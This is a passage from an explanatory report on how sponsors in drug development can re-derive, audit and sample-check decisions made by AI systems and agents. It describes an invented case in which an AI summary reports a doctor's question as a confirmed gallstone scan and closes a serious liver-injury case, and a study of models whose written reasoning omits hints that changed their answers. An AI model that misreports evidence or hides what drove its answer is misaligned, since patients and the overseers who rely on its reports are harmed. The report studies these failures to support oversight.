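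The central radiologists can't detect what the images don't show, such as a new tumour outside the scanned area, and they may not notice that a hospital failed to send a scan. Blinding can also lead to errors, because a radiologist who doesn't know that the patient had pneumonia may mistake the shadow it left for a tumour.

FDA statisticians can repeat a sponsor's analysis because sponsors submit data on each patient as well as finished tables. Suppose a sponsor reports that a drug helped 60 of 100 patients, compared with 45 of 100 on placebo. An FDA statistician notices that the sponsor counted 12 patients who left the trial early as successes. If she counts them as failures, the drug's total falls to 48, and most of its advantage over placebo disappears. The agency sometimes also checks the evidence the data came from. In suspected cases of serious liver injury caused by a drug, the FDA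 has found it helpful to have its own reviewers or outside experts examine the biopsy slides.

An FDA statistician has no stake in the sponsor's result, but she usually knows it before she starts her reanalysis. Her main limitation is that she works with what the investigators recorded. If a hospital never wrote down a patient's side effect, she won't find it. FDA inspectors compare some hospital records with the submitted data, but they can't visit every site.

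US manufacturing rules require a simpler form of re-derivation in factories. When one person calculates how much of a batch's expected yield the factory produced, a second person must verify the calculation independently. If automated equipment does the calculation, one person must still verify it.

Suppose an operator writes that a batch produced 96,500 of a possible 100,000 tablets, a yield of 95.6%. A colleague who repeats the division gets 96.5% and catches the error. But if the operator also misread the counter, which showed 69,500, the colleague will still get 96.5% from the written figure and sign. To catch that error, she has to check the counter's record. The division is the same either way, but she has re-derived the yield only if she takes the count from that record.

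### ICH M7 and two kinds of prediction

ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities that could damage DNA, lets a company use software to predict the result of an Ames test before it tests an impurity. In an Ames test, scientists expose bacteria to a substance and look for mutations. The guideline calls for two programs, one that applies rules experts have written about dangerous chemical structures and one that finds statistical patterns in past test results. An expert can then review the predictions and overrule them.

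Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, report how this worked for 17 compounds chosen because the programs were likely to struggle with them:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Statistical program | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Both programs, treating a warning from either as a warning | 5 | 9 | 3 |
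| After expert review | 11 | 5 | 1 |

Adding the second program caused more false alarms, and the answers improved only when experts looked into why the programs disagreed. For one compound, the statistical program predicted no mutations with 58% confidence, a score that normally corresponds to about 75% accuracy. The experts checked the examples behind the prediction and found that none contained the chemical group that had triggered the rule-based program's warning. They dismissed the statistical prediction, and the laboratory test was positive for mutations.

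The experts also overruled a warning from the rule-based program, which had flagged a compound because the body could turn it into a potentially harmful substance. Chemicals closely related to that substance had tested negative, so the experts classified the compound as harmless, and it tested negative too.

Foster and colleagues work for Lhasa Limited, which sells both programs, and they caution that 17 compounds are too few for firm conclusions. The reviewers saw both predictions before reaching a view, so this was a thorough review of the evidence but not a full re-derivation. The study still illustrates the competence reviewers need. Foster and colleagues recommend expertise in genetic toxicology, chemistry and drug metabolism, which may take more than one person.

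The method misses errors that the two programs share. On ordinary compounds they agree in 70 to 85% of cases, and at least 10% of those shared answers are wrong. Both programs also depend on the Ames test. Carboxylic acid halides can test positive merely because they react with a common laboratory solvent to form something else that damages DNA. Two programs and an expert could all predict such a result correctly and still be wrong about the impurity. Expert reviewers also passed two compounds as harmless that tested positive.

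### A liver injury blamed on gallstones

An invented case shows what re-derivation involves. Six weeks into a phase 2 trial, a 52-year-old woman develops nausea and abdominal pain and spends a night in hospital. On 1 March, the sponsor receives her records. Its AI system produces a two-line summary: an ultrasound scan has confirmed gallstones, which explain the raised liver test results, and the event is not related to the study drug. The software then closes the case.

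On 20 March, a physician in the safety department re-derives the decision on the case from the hospital records, without access to the summary. The sponsor has already set two questions: whether the case meets the criteria for a potential Hy's law case, and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the study drug caused the injury.

Hy's law comes from an observation by Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist. Before liver transplants were available, 10 to 50% of patients died when a drug injured their liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice. The liver has a lot of spare capacity for clearing bilirubin, so a rise in bilirubin from this kind of injury means much of the liver is no longer working properly.

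The physician starts with three blood tests. ALT is an enzyme that leaks out of injured liver cells, and alkaline phosphatase typically rises when something blocks the flow of bile. She divides each result by the laboratory's upper limit of normal:

| Test | Result | Upper limit | Result ÷ limit | Hy's law criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT (units per litre) | 210 | 40 | 5.25 | At least 3 |
| Bilirubin (mg per decilitre) | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.33 | More than 2 |
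| Alkaline phosphatase (units per litre) | 110 | 120 | 0.92 | Not substantially raised |

All three results fit. In FDA training slides, Avigan (2018) gives thresholds for the last criterion. Alkaline phosphatase should be less than twice its limit, and a ratio called R should be above 5.

R = (ALT ÷ its limit) / (alkaline phosphatase ÷ its limit) = 5.25 / 0.92 = 5.7

This points to injured liver cells more than to a blocked bile duct. The margin isn't large. If her alkaline phosphatase had been 126 instead of 110, R would have been exactly 5.

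The FDA counts these blood test results as a Hy's law case only if nothing else explains the injury, so the physician checks for other causes. The hepatitis A, B and C tests are negative. The woman's blood pressure was normal throughout, and she hardly drinks. The file has no information on whether she took painkillers or herbal products, so the physician asks the trial site to call her, and she says she took none. The autoimmune tests aren't back yet.

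That leaves disease of the bile ducts, for which the FDA recommends a scan. The physician finds "?gallstones, ultrasound requested" in the emergency doctor's notes, but no scan report. She calls the hospital, and its radiology department has no record of a scan. The woman went home before anyone did one.

This doesn't prove that she has no gallstones. A stone that blocks the duct briefly can raise ALT before alkaline phosphatase has had time to rise. On the other hand, many people have gallstones that never cause trouble, so even a scan showing some wouldn't necessarily explain the injury. The physician asks the trial site to arrange an ultrasound and records her conclusion:

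*Potential Hy's law case. Reasonable possibility that the study drug was the cause. No evidence of gallstones so far. Ultrasound and autoimmune tests pending. A stone in the bile duct would make me reconsider.*

She now opens the AI's summary for the first time and reads that a scan confirmed gallstones. The AI might have had a document she lacked, so she compares the files it received with her own. They are the same. The AI had reported the doctor's question as a finding.

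Hy's law also requires that more people on the drug than in the control group have ALT, or a related enzyme, AST, at least three times the limit. A physician can't check this from a single file. The sponsor's statisticians have to compare the groups across the trial, so this remains a potential Hy's law case for now. The FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025) recommends how to assess such combined safety data.

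### What happens after the conclusion changes

The woman's care comes first. According to the FDA, investigators should consider stopping a drug when ALT is more than three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin is more than twice. She is above both thresholds. The investigators should also repeat her liver tests two or three times a week at first, and follow her until the results return to normal, because the injury can get worse for days or weeks after she stops taking the drug.

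The physician's conclusion also means the sponsor has to report the case. The event is serious because the woman was in hospital overnight. It is unexpected if the investigator's brochure mentions only mild rises in liver enzymes, since this injury is more severe. Under the eCFR, a single case of an event closely associated with drugs, such as liver injury, can count as evidence of a causal relationship. Before the report goes out, someone also has to find out whether the woman received the drug or the placebo; in this example, she received the drug.

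The FDA wants sponsors to report a potential Hy's law case promptly, even before they have excluded every other cause, so the pending ultrasound is no reason to wait. The fialuridine trial shows why, because its participants had hepatitis B, which can itself damage the liver, and so there was always another possible explanation for a liver injury. After five of them died, an FDA task force investigated, and in 1994 the agency proposed changes to its reporting rules, largely on the task force's advice (*Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials*).

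If a sponsor first considers an event not reportable and later determines that it is, the sponsor must report it as soon as possible and within 15 calendar days of the new determination, which in this case means by 4 April. The report goes to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug, so other hospitals can check their own patients. Under the regulation, filing a report is not an admission that the drug was to blame.

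If the injury had been life-threatening, re-derivation would probably have come too late, because the deadline would have been 8 March, seven days after the sponsor first received the information. Even with the longer limit, participants at other hospitals took the drug for 19 days while the case remained closed. For urgent safety reports, the sponsor therefore needs to re-derive the case before the software can close it.

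The case could also affect the drug's future. The FDA regards one Hy's law case in a trial programme as worrying and two as highly predictive of severe liver injury (death or the need for a transplant) in wider use. It estimates that such injury occurs at roughly a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases, so two cases among 1,000 participants suggest severe injury in about one patient in 5,000. If the sponsor attributes one of them to gallstones, the estimate falls to one in 10,000, and the warning looks much weaker.

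Trials of dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, produced two Hy's law cases in about 1,000 people. The FDA did not approve the drug, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, later revealed fatal liver injury. A single case in trials of tasosartan, another blood pressure drug, led the FDA to ask for far more trial data, and the developer stopped developing it.

The ultrasound may still show a stone in the woman's bile duct, in which case the physician would reconsider and send the FDA a follow-up report. The physician's first conclusion would still have been reasonable given the evidence she had, while the AI's summary would have been right by luck.

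### When two qualified people disagree

Another physician might have read the same file and decided that a passing gallstone was the more likely cause, without either physician making an obvious mistake. Because careful people can disagree like this, a physician who re-derives a decision and reaches a different conclusion from the AI hasn't shown that the AI was wrong.

The FDA acknowledges that no finding, even from a biopsy, makes a diagnosis of drug-induced liver injury certain. The three specialists in the US network sometimes give different scores after reading the same documents, so the network needs a procedure for settling disagreements.

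But the disagreement is useful because it indicates how uncertain the decision is. Suppose 95% of qualified physicians would blame the drug in a clear case, and 60% would in a borderline one. Two physicians chosen at random would disagree in 9.5% of clear cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and about five times as often, in 48% of cases, when the case is borderline (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A sponsor that knows a case is borderline can order another test, watch the other participants more closely or delay a dose increase. A sponsor with only the AI's answer wouldn't know it had a reason to take these steps.

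Two physicians will agree about half the time even on borderline cases, so agreement doesn't prove that a case is clear, and one disagreement can't measure precisely how uncertain it is. A sponsor can learn more by having two physicians independently assess a sample of cases without AI. If they disagree in 15% of cases, and the AI disagrees with a physician in 16%, the AI's disagreements may be ordinary differences of opinion. If the AI disagrees in 35%, something else is probably wrong.

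How much disagreement to tolerate also depends on its cause. In the gallstone case, the physician and the AI disagreed about whether a scan existed, and a phone call settled it. If they had applied different thresholds, the sponsor could have settled it by checking its written criteria. A disagreement reflects real uncertainty only when both have the same facts and criteria but weigh the evidence differently. The sponsor needs to know the reasons for each conclusion to tell these situations apart. Critics of the US network's method say it doesn't make clear how the experts reached their final assessments, so no one can reassess them later (*Drug, Herb, and Dietary Supplement Hepatotoxicity*).

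European law already requires sponsors to report some disagreements. Under *Safety Reporting*, an annex to the EU's regulation on clinical trials, a sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's view of whether the drug caused the harm. If the sponsor disagrees, it must send the regulator both opinions. If the doctor who treated the woman suspected the drug, the sponsor could not replace that opinion with the AI's explanation that gallstones caused the harm. A 2026 working document from the Council of the EU on revising the regulation keeps this rule and would also require sponsors to explain in the trial protocol what they use any AI tool for.

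## What records are needed when the system is an agent?

In the gallstone case, the physician found the AI's mistake quickly because both had worked from the same hospital files. An agent chooses its own material and passes results from one component to the next, so a reviewer who sees only the answer can't tell what evidence it is based on. To check the work, the reviewer needs an execution trace, a record of what the agent retrieved, which tools it called, what its components passed to each other, and where a person intervened.

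### A ranking that goes wrong between two components

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, gives an example from site selection. One component of the agent correctly extracts the trial's requirements from the protocol, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past enrolment. But the hand-off to the next step leaves out the hospitals' current capacity, so the resulting ranking of hospitals is misleading even though each component worked.

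The example comes from interviews with experts, and the team doesn't present it as an incident that happened. Some invented numbers show why it would be hard to spot:

| Hospital | Patients enrolled per month in past trials | Patients it could enrol per month now |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 1 |
| East | 3 | 3 |
| South | 2 | 2 |

North's research nurses are busy with a competing trial. The agent ranks North first and gives as its reason that North enrolled the most patients in the past, which is true. A sponsor that opens North for a year expects 48 patients but gets 12.

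A reviewer who checks the explanation against North's records will find nothing wrong, so she has to see what the ranking component received. She could also use the trace to work out what to repair. If the agent never looked up capacity, the fault is in the search. If it found the figures but didn't pass them on, the fault is in the hand-off.

### Why a second run doesn't recreate the first

A reviewer who has no trace of an agent's run could run the agent again, but it may not do the same thing twice. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six language models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

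The order in which the agents used tools scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the details they entered into the tools, such as search terms, scored 0.69. The final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Differences in the details did little harm in these tasks because many were equivalent, like "Alice" and "alice". The choice of tools mattered more. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where that choice was most stable and 61.2% where it was less stable. The details could matter more in drug development. A search for liver injuries since 2023 would miss a 2021 report that a search since 2020 would find, even if both used the same tool.

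Yagubyan tested models that are now old and left the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, at 1. A company can set it to 0 and fix the model version. Under those conditions, *ContractBench* (2026) reports the same result in all three runs for 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task. That is far more consistent, but three runs are a weak test because an agent that gives a different result 10% of the time would still give the same result in all three about 73% of the time.

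Some variation remains even at temperature 0, because tools can return different outputs and computers can round numbers slightly differently (*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, 2026). The data also change. If North's competing trial has ended by the time somebody reruns the agent, the new ranking may be correct without showing what went wrong the first time.

### What the trace has to hold

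Burugupalli and colleagues list what a company should capture for every run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar list, which includes the plans an agent considered and rejected. Together they cover the following:

| Item in the trace | What it lets a reviewer establish |
|---|---|
| The request, the instructions and who started the run | Which question the agent answered, and whether the wording favoured an answer |
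| The inputs as they stood that day | What the agent could have known at the time |
| Versions of the model, prompts and tools | Whether earlier test results apply, and which other decisions share a flaw |
| Searches, with the sources used and passed over | Whether the agent ignored relevant evidence |
| Tool calls, with settings, results, errors and retries | Whether a calculation was the right one and actually worked |
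| Plans, intermediate results and hand-offs | Where a fact disappeared or changed |
| Human interventions | What a person saw, when she saw it and what she changed |
| Actions that followed | Whether the decision has already taken effect |

Some of these records are harder to keep than they seem. The company has to save a copy of the hospitals' capacity register, or be able to restore the version the agent saw, because the register behind a link will have changed by next month. For sources the agent passed over, the system can log search results that the agent didn't open, but not documents that the search never returned.

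A log entry that reads "approved, 14:02" is also of little use by itself. If the trace shows that the manager opened the ranking at 14:01 and never opened the capacity figures, a later reviewer can judge how much to rely on the approval.

Ordinary software logs usually fall short of this. *Proof of Execution* (2026) notes that common tracing tools observe a run for debugging, not to show that each step was authorised or to replay it. Lenders have met the same problem, because US law requires them to tell applicants why they were refused credit. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in one production system, none of the agent frameworks could produce an adequate record of each decision without extra software. The developers had to record the messages between agents, and the error in the site ranking also occurred in messages of this kind.

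When several companies are involved, it can become unclear who is responsible for the trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that failures emerge at the boundaries between organisations. The Singapore document makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent. If this is a contractor, the contract should give the sponsor access to the trace, since the sponsor remains legally responsible for the trial.

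Somebody could also alter a trace afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on the subject and found little reporting of protection against this. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes that agents sign each log entry and store a digital fingerprint of it in a shared ledger, so that an altered entry would no longer match its fingerprint. The proposal is untested, and a signature can't show that the system logged everything.

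### What the electronic-records rules cover

The FDA's main rule on electronic records and signatures is 21 CFR Part 11. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires companies to validate their systems, restrict access and keep time-stamped audit trails. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company has to keep the trail at least as long as the record. If someone edits North's score by hand, the trail should show who changed it and when, and the old score should still be readable.

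The rule fits agents less well. Its audit trail covers "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". An agent that reads two documents and skips 38 hasn't created, modified or deleted any of them, so on a narrow reading the trail could be complete without any record of the search. It's also unclear whether an agent counts as an operator.

Companies must also validate a system for "consistent intended performance". Consistency is simple to test when the same input always gives the same output, but an agent may take several acceptable routes to one answer. A company would have to define which differences matter. For example, it might allow the agent to run searches in a different order but not to rank a different hospital first.

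Part 11 also calls for checks on the order of steps where appropriate. A company can't fix every step of an agent's work in advance, but it could block the ranking until the capacity figures have arrived, which would have prevented the error in the example. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which such constraints didn't reduce accuracy, though the experiment covered only five to ten runs of one workflow.

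The legal duty to keep a full trace is weaker than these provisions suggest. IntuitionLabs' *GxP Audit Trails for AI* (2026), a guide by a company that sells AI training to drug makers, notes that using AI doesn't automatically make every prompt or intermediate output a regulated record. A company must first work out which records the underlying GxP rules require. IntuitionLabs also reports that in 2003 the FDA said it would not, for the time being, enforce some of Part 11's own requirements, including those on validation and audit trails, although the underlying rules still applied.

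Inspectors also apply data-integrity principles known as ALCOA, under which records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Later versions, ALCOA+ and ALCOA++, add that records should be complete, consistent, enduring, available and traceable.

Complete records are particularly important for agents. Suppose an agent ranks North first in one run out of five, and a manager who likes North keeps rerunning it. She has a 67% chance of getting the ranking she wants within five runs. If she saves only that run, every entry in the record is accurate, but the record omits the runs that ranked something else first.

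The EU published draft revisions of its manufacturing rules on documentation (Chapter 4) and computerised systems (Annex 11) on 7 July 2025, together with a draft Annex 22, according to *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4*. GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates* explains that the new Chapter 4 would make the ALCOA++ principles mandatory. The Annex 11 draft would strengthen requirements for audit trails and supplier oversight. Its drafting group still had to work through about 2,900 comments when GMP Publishing last described its progress. Neither Chapter 4 nor Annex 11 would apply to an agent that selects trial sites, because both cover only manufacturing.

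### How VITAL fills the gap

VITAL stands for Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence. Its authors come from the drug maker AstraZeneca, the chip company NVIDIA, the research contractor IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine. They reviewed 113 sources, compared existing rules and standards, and interviewed 18 experts between January and March 2026.

Of the 113 sources, 98 dealt with models that change or become less accurate over time, and 42 dealt with agents that behave differently on each run. Ninety dealt with human oversight in general, but only five dealt with the limits of an agent's autonomy and the points where a person must approve its work. The literature therefore often recommends human oversight without settling where the person should step in.

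The comparison of rules, including Part 11 and the draft Annex 22, found good coverage of intended use, data governance and change control. But few of the rules define how to reconstruct what an agent did between the request and the answer. The experts also wanted this kind of record and thought the amount of evidence should grow with the risk.

The framework has four layers:

1. **Frame.** The company defines what the agent is for, which data it may use, what it must not do and how risky the use is.
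2. **Establish.** It sets up eight kinds of control, for example minimal access rights, approved sources and oversight of suppliers.
3. **Validate.** It tests how the agent plans, uses tools, retrieves evidence, coordinates its components and works with people. The tests include repeated runs and cases with missing or conflicting data.
4. **Document.** It keeps ten categories of evidence in proportion to the risk. A short decision record explains what the company authorised, which findings decided the matter, which tests failed and what would reopen the decision.

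### The risk ladder and the four applications

The company starts grading risk by placing the agent on a scale from A1 to A10. An A1 agent only retrieves text. At A2 it summarises, at A3 it points out patterns and at A4 it applies fixed rules. An A5 agent makes recommendations, and an A6 agent adapts them to circumstances such as staffing. An A7 agent carries out actions that people have approved in advance. An A8 agent plans its own steps towards a goal, an A9 agent balances competing goals and an A10 agent changes its own behaviour over time.

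The level should reflect what the agent could do if its controls failed. If an agent is supposed to be read-only but has a password that lets it change the trial database, the company has to count that access when setting the level.

The company then multiplies:

risk = level × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The factors for reversibility and transparency each range from 1 to 1.5, and the factor for patient impact ranges from 1 to 3. A score below 5 is low, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and anything above 35 is critical.

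VITAL's minimum categories correct some odd results. A tool that only looks up a dose for a nurse is at A1, so it could score 3, which is low, even with the maximum patient factor, but VITAL classifies any use with that factor as at least very high. An agent that closes reports of liver failure by itself would be at A7, and if the company counts this as a safety-critical action, the use is critical regardless of the other factors.

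Burugupalli and colleagues applied the framework to four uses. They also repeated the calculation with smaller multipliers to see whether the categories would change:

| Use | Calculation | Category | With smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of a disease and its current treatments | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.0 | High | 8.8, moderate |
| Site selection | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate | 6.1, moderate |
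| Enrolment forecasts and remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparison of trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | 17.6, high |

The first two are simplified descriptions of real AstraZeneca systems, and the other two are illustrations. Each can make a mistake and still give a plausible answer. For example, the enrolment agent may correctly identify that a trial is behind schedule but attribute the delay to the hospitals when the cause is overly strict eligibility criteria.

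The low score for site selection is debatable. The team's example of an A6 agent ranks sites by capacity and competing trials, yet the site selection agent gets 5.5. Their reason is that it doesn't act on its rankings, but the enrolment agent doesn't act either and gets 6. They also see no plausible patient impact, although the choice of hospitals affects which patients can join a trial.

### Human review as something to test

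In VITAL, a company sets an agent's risk score before it considers human review, so it can't call the agent low-risk just because somebody approves the output. Review is one of the controls, and the company has to show that it works. Review counts as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A person needs much the same things for re-derivation.

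For the site-selection agent, a company could delete the capacity figures from the hand-off in 20 test runs and count how often the reviewer notices. If she sees only the final ranking, she will probably miss the deletion in all 20, and more training won't help. A line on her screen reading "current capacity: missing" might help her notice.

This is VITAL's most useful contribution, because it turns "a human reviews the output" into a claim that a test can disprove. But the paper doesn't report results of such a test or specify how many failures a reviewer should catch.

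### What nobody has tested about VITAL

AstraZeneca funded the work, and most of the authors are from companies that build, sell or use such systems. They have practical knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also have a stake in a method that allows agents to be used in regulated work. They keep the interview transcripts, the source code and the data confidential, so others can't check how the two real systems performed.

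The team chose the multipliers to illustrate the method and did not base them on data about past failures. With the smaller set of multipliers, three of the four uses moved down a category. The team acknowledges this and advises companies to calibrate the numbers themselves, but a company that wants less paperwork could then choose numbers that reduce it.

There is also no test yet of whether different assessors reach the same result. One might score site selection as the team did and get 6.9, which is moderate. Another, without misreading any definition, might place it at A6 and choose 1.25 for all three factors, because a badly chosen hospital delays the trial by months and excludes some patients. That would give a score of 11.7, which is high.

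The team plans a 12- to 18-month study of three to five agents to measure how well assessors agree and how many known failures the tests detect. The study would run at least at AstraZeneca and IQVIA, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

### Why the agent's written reasoning is only a lead

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer.

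*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether AI models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Young gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion that a certain answer was right. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The 2025 experiment that Young built on, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

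A company that saves only the explanation in a model's answer may also lose the more informative text, which is in the working notes. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of their answers did.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and planted hints in exam questions are unlike most work in drug development. He also cites researchers who argue that incomplete reasoning can still help people monitor a model. That seems right, provided the reviewer treats the reasoning as a lead to check.

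Suppose a manager mentions in a request to the site-selection agent that the company has a good relationship with North. The agent ranks North first and gives only past enrolment as its reason. The reviewer can confirm from the trace that the agent retrieved the enrolment figures, but not that they determined the ranking. To test whether the remark matters, she restores the saved inputs and runs the agent ten times with it and ten times without it. If North comes first in nine runs with the remark and three without, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The remark probably influences the agent, though the experiment can't prove that it did so in the original run.

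### An accurate record of a wrong decision

A trace can show exactly what an agent did without showing that the decision was right. Wang and colleagues distinguish between information that influenced an agent and evidence that supports its conclusion. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action, but it isn't evidence for the agent's conclusion.

In the gallstone case, a trace would have shown that the system opened the emergency doctor's note and never opened a scan report. The physician could have found the error in minutes instead of calling the hospital. She would still have had to judge from the blood tests and the patient's history whether the drug was a possible cause.

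The decision can also be wrong even when the trace shows no errors. If North's staff had entered the wrong capacity in the register, the agent could have retrieved it, passed it on correctly and ranked the hospitals as intended. An agent that kept no records may still have picked the best hospital, though nobody could show why.

Some decisions also depend on value judgments that a record can't settle. Suppose an agent scores two trial designs out of ten for speed and for convenience to participants. Design A gets 9 for speed and 4 for convenience, and design B gets 6 and 7. If speed counts for 60% of the total, A scores higher, 7.0 to 6.4. If it counts for 40%, B scores higher, 6.6 to 6.0. The trace shows which weights the agent used, but the people who sign the protocol have to decide how many extra hospital visits a faster trial is worth.

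## Which decisions should be re-derived, and what can replace it?

An execution trace makes it easier to re-derive a decision, but a qualified person still has to read the evidence. Suppose a company receives 100,000 side-effect reports a year and a physician needs 30 minutes to re-derive each assessment. Re-deriving them all would take 50,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time physicians, and AI would save the company very little time. The company therefore has to choose which decisions to re-derive and find other checks for the rest.

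### A rule of choice

The company can ask three questions about each kind of decision:

1. Could a wrong decision seriously harm someone or ruin a trial?
2. Would somebody notice the mistake and undo it before the harm occurs?
3. Does the decision rest mainly on the AI's output?

If a decision could cause serious harm, people couldn't undo it in time, and they have no strong evidence besides the AI's answer, a qualified person should re-derive it before it takes effect. This applies to every such decision. If the harm could be serious but people could undo the decision in time or have strong evidence besides the AI's answer, the company can re-derive a sample of the decisions or only the part based on the AI's answer. If the harm would be minor, an ordinary review or an automated check is enough.

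The FDA's draft guidance already covers consequence and influence, and VITAL's risk score includes reversibility.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can people undo it in time? | AI's influence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human dose | Death or lasting injury | No | High if a model proposes the dose | Re-derive it every time |
| Site ranking | Months of delay, some patients left out | Partly, by opening more sites | High for hospitals below the cut-off | Re-derive the figures that decide the order |
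| One side-effect report among thousands | Anything from none to a death | Only if somebody reopens the case | High if software can close it | Re-derive reports with danger signs and a random sample of the rest |
| Formatting change | Usually none | Yes | High, but on a trivial matter | Compare the two versions automatically |

A pharmacologist who hasn't seen the model's proposal can calculate the first human dose from the cell experiments and receptor data, as the industry taskforce did for TGN1412 after the trial. This might take a few days, once per drug. If she calculates 0.001 mg/kg and the model proposed 0.1 mg/kg, the team has to explain the difference before anyone takes the drug. If people worked out the dose themselves and used AI only to tidy their report, they have already derived it from the evidence.

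For the site ranking, an operations manager could phone the top five hospitals and two or three that the agent rejected and ask how many patients each could enrol now. In the earlier example, one call to North would have exposed the mistake.

Side-effect reports are harder, because nobody knows in advance which of the thousands are dangerous. The company can set fixed danger signs, such as a death, a hospital stay or a liver enzyme more than three times its upper limit, and have a physician re-derive the decision on every report that contains one. It should look for these signs in the original report rather than the AI's summary, because a system that files liver failure as "abnormal liver test" would otherwise also exempt the case from the physician's check.

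Even a formatting change needs to be checked. If an AI tool restyles a cell therapy protocol and drops the superscripts, a dose of 10⁶ cells becomes 106, and a program that compares only the characters will find no difference. The comparison has to include superscripts, or a person has to check the doses.

### How many cases to sample

A company can use a random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong in the reports without danger signs. If a share *p* of all cases contains an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is:

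(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The company sets *p* to the highest error rate it would accept and chooses *n* so that this chance is at most 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the company needs 299 cases. If a physician finds no errors in them, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 cases.

If *n* cases contain no errors, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. The full formula also works for other confidence levels, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes is an advantage for small trials. For 99% confidence, the company replaces 0.05 with 0.01 and needs 459 cases.

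These numbers assume that the physician catches every error. If she catches only a share *s* of them, she will find errors in *s* × *p* of the cases, and the formula becomes:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *s* × *p*)

A physician who catches 60% of errors needs to review 498 cases for the 1% limit and 4,992 for the 0.1% limit. At 30 minutes each, 498 cases take 249 hours, far less than 50,000 hours. The company can estimate *s*, the share of errors she catches, by planting errors, and it should hide the AI's answers from her.

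If she finds one error in 299 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The company can't discard that result and keep drawing new samples until one has no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one error-free sample in ten attempts.

A limit of 1% can also be far too high. In the earlier triage example, the system set aside 85,600 reports as non-urgent, and 100 of them were urgent. A sample of 299 has a 70% chance of containing none of the 100. The company would then correctly say that fewer than 1% of these reports were urgent, but that limit would allow for almost 856 urgent reports. The company would need to sample about 2,560 reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one urgent report.

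Sampling measures how well the system works but does very little for any one patient. If the report on the woman with liver injury is among the 85,600, a sample of 299 has about a 1 in 290 chance of including it. Nobody reads the reports outside the sample, and finding no errors in the sample doesn't correct any in the rest. When the company does find an error, it can search for similar cases. After the gallstone mistake, for example, it could search every closed report for a scan that a doctor requested but never received.

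A sample also describes only the system and reports the company had at the time. If the supplier updates the model, or a new drug brings in a different kind of patient, the company needs a new sample.

### When nobody can repeat the inference

Some predictions use too much data for a person to re-derive. Suppose researchers expose liver cells to a molecule and measure the activity of 20,000 genes. From these measurements, a model predicts that the molecule won't injure people's livers. A toxicologist can't weigh 20,000 numbers and reach her own prediction, but she can check whether the measurements belong to the right molecule, whether the laboratory handled the cells properly and whether the molecule resembles those in the training data.

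The researchers can instead test the model on drugs whose effects on people they already know. This is fairly cheap, but there may not be enough of these drugs. Even if the model flags all 50 harmful drugs in a test, it could still miss almost 6% of other harmful drugs, by the same formula as above. The new molecule may also work in a way that none of the 50 did.

A prospective test is stronger, because nobody can adjust the model to results that don't exist yet. The sponsor records each prediction before the first human trial and compares it with what happens to the volunteers. The sponsor may wait years for enough results, and learns nothing about the molecules it dropped. A randomised trial can show whether using the model improves results, as the heart failure trial did for patient matching. Such a trial is practical for a task with thousands of patients, but few companies have enough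 drugs to test a molecule-selection model that way.

Sponsors can also design the work so that a wrong prediction does little harm. PROCOVA does this with randomisation. For the liver model, the sponsor could start with a very low dose, give it to one volunteer at a time and repeat the liver tests every few days. If the model wrongly predicted that the molecule was safe, the investigators would have a good chance of seeing a mild injury before a serious one. These precautions don't help when the model wrongly rejects a good molecule, so the sponsor would also have to run laboratory tests on a few of the molecules it predicts are harmful.

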